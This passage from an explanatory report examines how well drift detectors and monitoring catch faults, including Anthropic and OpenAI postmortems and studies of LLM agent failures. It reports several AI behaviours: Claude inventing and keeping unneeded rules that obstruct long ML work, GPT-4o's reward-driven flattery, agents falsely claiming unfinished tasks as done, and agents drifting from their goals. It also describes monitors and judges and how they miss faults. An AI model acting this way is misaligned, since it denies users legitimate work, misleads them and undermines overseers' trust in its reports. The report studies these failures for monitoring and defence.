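| IBDD | 7.0 | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |
| UDetect | 4.7 | 1,446 | 248 | 20% |

D3 came first despite missing three of the five changes, because it detected the other two quickly and seldom raised a false alarm. An engineer who must catch every change would prefer BNDM. But at its measured rate, BNDM would raise roughly ten false alarms over the whole stream, twice the number of real changes.

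These figures also overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. Lukats and colleagues tried dozens of settings for most detectors and picked the best one using the correct answers, which an engineer wouldn't have. Bad settings made some detectors useless. The researchers discarded about half of UDetect's results across the streams, and more than a third of OCDD's, because the detectors either never raised an alert or raised alerts at regular intervals regardless of the data.

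### Large and sudden changes

Lukats and colleagues provide some evidence that drift detectors work well when a change is large and sudden. They created two artificial streams with a sudden change every 5,000 cases, 30 in all. At their best settings, BNDM and SPLL found every change in both streams with at most one false alarm in each. D3 also found every change, although it had missed most of those in the insect data. BNDM took an average of 35 cases to detect a change in one stream and 94 in the other.

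Faults can be large and sudden too. When somebody changes a data format and wipes out the order dates, a detector has a good chance of catching the fault because the inputs change completely from one minute to the next. It is less likely to detect that the shop's product index is slowly going out of date.

The tests give little information about slow changes. Lukats and colleagues left them out of their artificial streams because researchers have no agreed way to score how well detectors handle them. If a change lasts for 10,000 cases, it isn't clear whether detection delay should be measured from its beginning, middle or end. If the data never stop changing, no alert can be counted as a false alarm.

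Many existing artificial streams contain only concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. No label-free detector can find this kind of drift, so Lukats and colleagues had to build streams in which the inputs changed as well. The result of a test on artificial data therefore depends heavily on what its designers decided to change.

### When the measure picks the winner

On the ten real streams without a usable answer key, Lukats and colleagues had to use two proxies. One was the accuracy of a model that restarts after each alert. The other, lift per drift, is the gain in accuracy over a model trained once at the start, divided by the number of alerts. If 20 alerts raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, the lift is half a point per alert.

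The two measures rank detectors differently. Accuracy tends to rise with the number of alerts until the model restarts too often to learn, while lift per drift tends to rise as alerts become rarer. IBDD achieved the best accuracy on five of the 11 streams, more than any other detector, but never the best lift per drift. It also came second to last by mean time ratio on the insect data, so someone who chose a detector by accuracy alone would have picked one of the worst at finding the known changes.

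One stream shows how the wrong behaviour can raise accuracy. It contains images of 40 types of outdoor object, mostly sorted by type, so guessing that each image shows the same type as the one before is right about 90% of the time. The best model with a detector reached 81%. On such data, a detector that keeps restarting the model does well, because the model is then trained mostly on the latest type of object, which the next image probably shows too.

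*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a newer evaluation, has the same limitation. It compared 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones, which contained electricity prices and network traffic. Each artificial stream had 40,000 cases and three changes at known positions, so Khan and Sadaoui could have counted missed changes and false alarms, but they reported only the AUROC of the adapted model. The table gives averages for methods that used a Hoeffding tree.

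| Method | Sudden changes | Gradual changes | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector in each column | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy Weighted Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Ensembles, which combine several models, did far better on the artificial data than single models with a detector. But part of this advantage may come from combining models and be unrelated to drift. One of the ensembles, the Adaptive Random Forest, contains drift detectors itself, so its success isn't evidence against them.

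On one artificial stream with sudden changes, the tree's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 with 10 of the 11 single detectors, hardly better than guessing. The detectors might have missed the changes, or raised so many false alarms that the tree kept starting again. The tree might also have learned too little from a window of just 50 recent cases. The AUROC doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The evaluation didn't include a tree without a detector, which would have shown whether the detectors helped at all.

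The results on real data call for extra caution. Two different detectors, FTDD and KSWIN, have identical scores on both real streams with both types of model, including an unusual 0.38 on the network data. The other detectors' scores are almost all the same as one another.

Benchmarks for anomaly detection can flatter detectors as well. Anomalies often last for many consecutive observations, and some evaluations count the whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any single observation in it. This rule, called point adjustment, makes sense for an engineer who needs only one alert per incident, but it also rewards guessing. Suppose 5% of all observations are anomalous, in stretches of 100. A detector that flags 2% of observations at random will hit at least one in

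1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

of the stretches. With point adjustment its F1 score is about 0.77, and without it 0.03. So a high score on such a benchmark means little unless the researchers also report how a random detector does.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a real, known change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used a model to check 239,235 chest X-rays, taken before and after the change at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, for signs of 14 conditions. They tracked the model's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, and ran a statistical test for drift in the images and the model's outputs.

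During the first wave of the pandemic, the AUROC stayed roughly the same, but the drift test detected the change after a delay. To an engineer who only wants to know whether the model still recognises the 14 conditions, the detection looks like a false alarm.

Kore and colleagues instead argue that hospitals should monitor drift as well as accuracy, because a change in the patients is a good reason to test the model again. Monitoring drift is especially useful where doctors' labels are slow or expensive to get, since the hospital can use drift alerts to decide when to get them. Their argument has some force, because a model can have a fault even when its average score is stable. It could keep its score on 14 conditions and still classify patients with a new disease as healthy. An average can also hide a lower score on one condition. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients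 from one hospital site, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

The drift test also detected some changes more easily than others. In artificial samples of 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% to trigger an alert. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. When they increased the share of men instead, the test needed a 40% increase to reach significance with 4,000 images, and with 500 images it never came close to significance. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so a warning could come too late.

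In the hospital data, nobody can be sure that the drift was harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, removed this doubt by creating a change that could not affect the model's answers. Their two chest X-ray models convert each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculate the outputs from weighted sums of these. Different internal numbers can produce the same sums. If an output were 2a − b, for instance, raising a by 1 and b by 2 would leave it unchanged:

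2(a + 1) − (b + 2) = 2a − b.

Badea and colleagues changed the internal numbers in this way at three strengths in each of two models. Every output stayed the same apart from rounding errors. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers still raised an alert in all six cases, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise or reducing the resolution. The internal monitor raised an alert in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. To find out whether larger drift meant greater harm, the researchers used measures of drift to predict how much the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) would worsen. Measures of drift in the internal numbers predicted this no better than assuming the average harm seen in other tests. Three measures based on the outputs were more accurate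 than that assumption.

Both models performed too poorly on the original images to meet the study's own quality requirement, and the alterations were artificial. The study therefore shows that a drift alert can be irrelevant to a model's answers, but not how often this happens in a hospital. The best monitor also depended on the type of harm. When Badea and colleagues measured harm by the loss of AUROC or F1 score, a measure of drift in the internal numbers predicted it best.

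## Did monitoring catch the faults in Claude and ChatGPT?

Tests on recorded data show how a single detector performs, but a company that runs a language model relies on many checks, from benchmarks to user ratings. Three accounts give some idea of how well such checks work together. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers bugs in the servers that run Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers problems in the company's programming tool. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

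The accounts describe seven faults, and the companies don't credit an automatic alert with discovering any of them. User complaints played a part in every case. Most of the faults got through because the tests didn't cover them or were too imprecise. Constant change in the system contributed to some.

| Fault | Start | Share affected | First signal | Fix | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests went to the wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | User complaints in early August | Sep 4 | 30 days |
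| Claude: stray characters in answers | Aug 25, 2025 | Not published | User complaints in late August | Aug 28 (Opus models), Sep 2 (Sonnet 4) | 3 to 8 days |
| Claude: likeliest next word went missing | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | Not published | User complaints in late August | Sep 4 (Haiku 3.5), Sep 12 (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | Mar 4, 2026 | Everyone who kept the default | User complaints soon afterwards | Apr 7 | 34 days |
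| Claude Code: repeated deletion of reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour or more | User complaints about forgetfulness | Apr 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: limit on answer length | Apr 16, 2026 | Users of three models | A wider test during the investigation | Apr 20 | 4 days |
| ChatGPT: flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Unease among expert testers before launch | Apr 28–29 | About 5 days |

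### Three server bugs

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From August 5, some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones.

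Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

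The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. The faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

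The third bug dated back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the calculation and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most likely. In August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This bug sometimes made a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

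Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases to small groups. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

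Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in traffic routing.

Anthropic acted faster on one model, Opus 4.1. It gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, until engineers reversed an update to the serving software on August 28, according to a notice quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* by the software developer Simon Willison. The dates match those of the stray-character bug, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. If this was the same bug, the engineers who fixed it in Opus 4.1 did not immediately find it in Sonnet 4. Willison adds that complaints about declining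 model quality often turn out to be unfounded, which may help explain why a company would hesitate to act on them.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, first described the misrouting bug on September 9, five weeks after it began. Anthropic posted notices much faster when requests failed outright. Its *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025) records a rise in errors that began at 14:30 UTC on September 4. The company posted a notice 21 minutes later, and errors were back to normal by 15:15. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an incident in June 2026 when about 10% of requests to several models failed, and the first notice appeared after six minutes. A failed request produces an error code, unlike a poor answer, but these times don't prove that a monitor noticed the errors before users did.

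### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults in spring 2026 were in the surrounding software that decides what text the model receives and how much reasoning it should do. The models and the servers were working properly.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic knowingly accepted that loss, a decision it later called the wrong tradeoff. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

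The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. The servers also cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but the cached copy is gone after an hour without activity. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once when a user returned after that long. From March 26, a bug caused Claude Code to delete it again at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw repetition and odd choices of tools.

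This bug also increased cache misses, which are an ordinary operational metric. Each deletion changed the text of the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. An alert for unusually frequent cache misses in resumed sessions might therefore have led engineers to the bug, even though cache misses do not measure the quality of answers.

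The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside the company. The other was a new way of displaying the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

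The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

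### An outside audit of Claude Code

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed her own records of Claude Code's behaviour. Her audit covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Her main finding was that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to reading much less first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

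Laurenzo also counted how often Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. A monitor tracking this count would have raised an alert.

But an alert would not have identified the cause, because Anthropic had made several other changes in the same weeks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, publicly replied to Laurenzo that one of these changes hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. He thought her analysis had probably misread at least part of the data as a result. Since early February, Opus 4.6 had also been adjusting how much it reasoned about each task. The shift in Laurenzo's data began in late February, before the first of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed, so those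 changes can't explain all of it. Her data also came from one group of users, whose projects may have become harder. Still, InfoQ points out that the symptoms she reported closely match the faults Anthropic later described.

Other outside measurements are harder to use. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives too little detail to judge the figure. The article also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. These tests compare different models, and the gaps are only one or two percentage points, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

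### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The new signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

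Besides praising users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness in offline evaluations, which use prepared questions rather than live users. The results generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

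The A/B test used some of the same signals as the training, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please its raters would score well because of that fault. The test compared two versions at the same time, so an outdated baseline was not the main problem. It correctly showed that users responded differently to the two versions, but OpenAI then treated approval as a proxy for quality.

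Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a somewhat different account. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the over-the-top praise and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on its favourable test results despite a warning from people.

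Users complained as soon as the update came out. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version was not a sound baseline either. OpenAI had released it in late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. The five days in the table therefore cover only the April update. Comparing that update with the March version could show whether flattery had increased, but not whether it had already been too common.

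### Four possible explanations

A monitor can miss a fault because ordinary variation hides it, because it affects few requests, because the measurements are too noisy, or because nobody measures the relevant property. Several of these reasons can apply to the same fault.

| Fault | Ordinary variation | Few requests affected | Noisy measurements | Property not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Yes, in early August | Yes, at first | Yes | Partly |
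| Stray characters | Possibly | Yes | Little evidence | Yes |
| Missing likeliest word | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Less reasoning by default | At first | No | No | No, Anthropic measured it and accepted the loss |
| Deletion of reasoning | Yes, at first | Yes | Little evidence | Yes, for resumed sessions |
| Limit on answer length | Little evidence | No | Possibly | Yes, the tests were too narrow |
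| Flattery | No | No | No | Yes |

All four explanations have at least some support in the case of the misrouting bug. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points in early August. Anthropic's tests probably could not have detected the bug anyway, because even a precise test can't reveal a routing error unless it uses the live routing. The company later promised to run quality tests continuously on the live servers, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

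Noise might also explain why the early tests of the length limit showed nothing. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model solves half of them. If two versions are equally good and their results are independent, the difference between their scores still has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/500) = 3.2 percentage points.

A real drop of 3 points would be hard to recognise in one such test. With 20,000 answers from each version, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points and the drop would be obvious. Anthropic emphasises the breadth of the later tests rather than their size, so the main weakness of the earlier set was probably that it contained too little of the kind of task on which performance fell.

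The A/B results for ChatGPT were clear enough for OpenAI to act on, so noise doesn't explain why the tests missed the flattery. The tests measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks before release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Which faults support the argument from change

Non-stationarity could have been the problem only if the normal level of complaints was changing. If complaints only fluctuate around a constant average, engineers can learn that average, and a method such as CUSUM will eventually detect a lasting rise. Anthropic does not report whether the normal level was changing, but a constant level seems unlikely for a service that keeps gaining users and releasing new models.

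The jump in complaints on August 29 is better evidence. The engineers could see that something had changed, but they had no clear way to link the complaints to any one change, because they had made other changes on August 25 and 26 and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. The deletion bug also partly supports the argument, because an unrelated experiment and a new display made it harder to reproduce. Laurenzo's audit shows the same difficulty from outside the company, since harmless and harmful changes overlapped in her data.

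OpenAI writes that users had also changed, and were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery can do more damage in such conversations than in a request for help with a spreadsheet, and OpenAI had not updated its tests to match the new use. This fits the argument from non-stationarity well. But OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a suitable standard and had not yet turned it into a test for new releases.

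The stray characters and the length limit are mainly examples of poor coverage. A check for unexpected Thai characters in an English answer doesn't depend on what was normal last month, and Anthropic added such a check after the incident. Engineers could test the length limit by running the same tasks with and without it. The missing-word bug is similar because it also had a fixed standard of comparison: the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors. It was still hard to find because it appeared only under certain conditions. The lower reasoning effort supports neither explanation, because Anthropic knew about the loss and misjudged how much users would mind.

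Anthropic could have detected even the misrouting bug without a model of normal behaviour, by checking whether each request reached the right kind of server. It later calculated the share of requests misrouted each hour, which suggests that the necessary records existed.

However, the right test is much easier to identify after a failure than before it. All seven faults followed changes the companies made themselves, and several of these changes created new ways to fail. For example, nobody needed to test resumed sessions with deleted reasoning until Claude Code began deleting it. Constant change can therefore cause poor test coverage, even when the missing test would have been simple.

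### What the companies changed

After the server bugs, Anthropic promised quality tests that could better tell working systems from broken ones, continuous testing on live servers, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate search for the likeliest tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

The events of spring 2026 partly tested these remedies. When users complained again, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were not the cause. This would be expected if the new server tests worked, although the company does not attribute it to them. But the remedies did not prevent or quickly reveal the faults in Claude Code. Neither the evaluations nor staff use reproduced the problems at first, and the first two changes stayed in place for 34 and 15 days.

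Anthropic then announced that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and gradual releases with longer trial periods for changes that might reduce intelligence. It plans to show its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with this extra code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug the engineers already knew about, and the company published no false alarm rate.

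There is little evidence on whether these later remedies worked. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) quotes Edwin Arbus of Anthropic, who denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed part of the behaviour to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules and keep following them when they are no longer useful. Anthropic had also noticed this in its own work, so it is unclear whether users found it first. The company was still working on a correction.

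This case also shows how hard it is to interpret complaints. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic had deliberately limited some answers about language-model research without telling users. A user who gets a poor answer can't easily tell a hidden restriction from an accidental fault. Asking the model doesn't settle this either. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports software entrepreneur Drew Breunig's warning that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

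OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional trial phase and to announce small updates more fully.

Later tests suggest that the model itself improved. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users said. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to measure things it had not looked for before, and in a sample of conversations it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. These findings do not show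 whether the new release process would catch another unexpected change in behaviour.

OpenAI also kept using the kind of measurement that had favoured the April update. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What published reports leave out

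These seven cases can't show what proportion of faults monitoring catches. Companies write long public reports mainly about faults that users have noticed, and Anthropic said in its 2025 account that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. If a test stops a faulty update before release, the company usually has nothing to explain to the public.

Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year and catches 95 of them before users notice. It might publish reports on the other five. A second company has five faults, misses them all and also publishes five reports. Nobody could tell from the reports alone which company has the better monitoring.

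The companies also had an interest in how the public understood the failures. During the Claude Code episode, users and competitors speculated that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that its capacity was strained but denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose. Outsiders can compare the published dates with users' reports, but they can't inspect the internal tests or the changes the company left out.

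The record also omits faults that neither users nor engineers noticed. A programmer who reads each answer may spot a decline and complain, but when Claude Code runs unattended in an automated process, the damage may appear only several tasks later, as a commenter quoted by InfoQ points out. User complaints may seem to detect faults better than they do, because the published cases are mostly faults that users could see.

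## What changes when the system is an agent?

Suppose the online shop gives its chatbot tools to look up orders, read the returns policy, create shipping labels and pay refunds. The chatbot is now an agent. Its engineers can record much more than before, because every tool call leaves a log entry, but it is harder to say what normal records look like.

### Why an agent has no stable normal

An agent may correctly make two tool calls for a customer who wants a label for a single parcel, and eleven for a customer who received half an order and paid with a gift card. It can also handle the same request in several valid ways, such as reading the policy before or after looking up the order. Six tools and five steps allow 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences, so past data will contain few or no examples of many correct ones. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI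 Trajectories*, point out that the path can vary even when the question, model and system prompt stay the same.

Behaviour also changes within a run. At each step, the model's input contains the task and everything that has happened so far:

input at step t = (task, action 1, result 1, …, action t−1, result t−1).

An agent's inputs at step 20 have a different distribution from those at step 2, even if nobody has changed the model, the tools or the mix of customers. If those stay the same, the distribution of complete runs can still stay the same over time, and engineers can compare whole runs with earlier ones. These comparisons become unreliable once the agent carries memory from one run to the next, or once its actions change the systems it works with.

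*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how a single action by a personal-assistant agent left its user without replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed. The agent had saved a note about a finished task in a file that the surrounding software treated as an instruction.

Over long runs, agents can also depart from the goal in their original instructions, which is called goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated agents with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and found that all of them tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long time or when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. It links this partly to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. How quickly agents drift in ordinary use is less clear. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable,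 but this figure comes from simulated workflows and depends on the assumptions behind them.

### Failures without an error message

If the refund tool rejects a call, it returns an error code, and ordinary telemetry shows the failure. But when the agent refunds the wrong order, every call succeeds, with a valid order number, the right format and a quick response. To recognise this fault, an engineer has to know which order the customer meant.

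An error can also turn into normal-looking text as it passes through the system. In one of Wu's cases, a malformed character made a request fail, and a script stored the error message in place of the notes that the next model was meant to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of an imaginary crisis at an AI platform, and the system sent it to the user in a routine digest.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it has not finished. The main dataset contained 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. A program checked the final state of the database in each run. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state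 of the system, which may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, so other differences between the tasks could equally explain the gap.

### Watching an agent step by step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested whether telemetry can reveal a fault while an agent is still working, using 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preprint contradicts itself on how realistic the runs were. Its introduction counts 770 with real tools, but a later section describes all of them as using real tools.

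The basic monitor turns each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and seven cover the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers. It keeps a separate CUSUM, a running total, of its prediction errors for text, uncertainty and action, and raises an alert when the largest of the three totals crosses a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that 5% of healthy validation runs would cross it.

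In most of the tests, Dubey inserted a fault at a known step. The table gives the range of detection rates across up to nine datasets of live runs.

| Inserted fault | Share of faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

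The monitor did best on faults that change what the agent does and worst on those that change only the content it works with. Adding nine measurements, such as how well a tool's result matches the query, roughly doubled the detection of corrupted content, from 28% to 59% in the abstract and from 27% to 58% in a table. Every monitor that checked for surprising steps missed slow goal drift. Slow drift makes each step look much like the one before, as the stale product index did in the earlier moving-baseline example.

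Results on inserted faults may not carry over to natural ones. In 30 runs with no inserted faults and the models set to answer more randomly than usual, 11 failed. Seven stopped without an answer, three contained invented figures and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three runs with invented figures, and ranked the failures as a group no higher than healthy runs. The sample is small, but these are the kind of failures an engineer would face. The false-alarm rate can also exceed its target. In a separate comparison on live runs, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%.

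### Why the remaining steps matter

A faulty server may keep producing evidence for weeks, whereas an agent's fault often provides no more evidence once the run ends. The CUSUM reasoning shows how much this matters. Suppose a run has 20 steps and the engineers accept a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. With a threshold of ln(g), each of the 20 possible starting steps adds a false-alarm risk of at most 1 in g, so it is enough to choose

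g = 20/0.05 = 400, which gives a threshold of ln(400) ≈ 6.

If nine steps remain after the fault begins, each has to provide about 0.67 units of evidence on average, which requires a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations in a normally distributed measurement. If only three steps remain, each has to provide 2 units, which requires a shift of 2 standard deviations.

Dubey's results on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group, follow this pattern. The monitor detected 51% of failures when at least nine steps remained, compared with 17% for a simpler detector that judged each step separately. Neither detected any failures when three or fewer steps remained. Only 53 of the 771 failed runs had nine or more steps left, and 61% had three or fewer. Overall, the monitor therefore caught 4.8% of failures, about the same as the share of healthy runs its threshold was meant to flag.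 Its scores still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745), so they might help an engineer decide which finished runs to read.

The number of steps left after a fault can also make one model's faults look harder to detect than another's. On matched tasks, the monitor caught 57% of faults in runs by the open model Qwen and 38% in runs by Gemini. Qwen's runs typically ended eight steps after the fault, and Gemini's ended after four. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the detection rates were 56% and 53%.

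In many agent failures, no one can identify the step at which the fault began. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first action that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such an action. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task, so these runs have no clear starting point for measuring detection delay.

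### What a language-model judge adds

Engineers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent is doing its job. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of the faults and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It detected all 21 cases in which the goal had changed, but only 18% of those in which the agent's context contained corrupted material. The statistical monitor caught every corrupted context in the same dataset.

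A likely explanation is that a judge can compare an action with the task, while the monitor reacts to unusual data without reference to the task. The two therefore complement each other, though not evenly, because the monitor also caught most abrupt goal changes in most datasets.

Engineers could save money by calling the judge only when the monitor signals a possible fault. In a simulation, Dubey first assumed a judge that catches 90% of faults, and this arrangement achieved 82% of the detection that judging every step would. With the judge's measured performance, the figure fell to 43%. The arrangement still needed only about 6% as many calls as judging every step.

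Judges did worse at detecting false claims of success. Advani tried five judge models with several kinds of prompt, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judges a full task specification didn't help. They tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident, and false successes contain such messages by definition. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, another judge labelled 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores were no better than guessing.

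### When simple detectors do well

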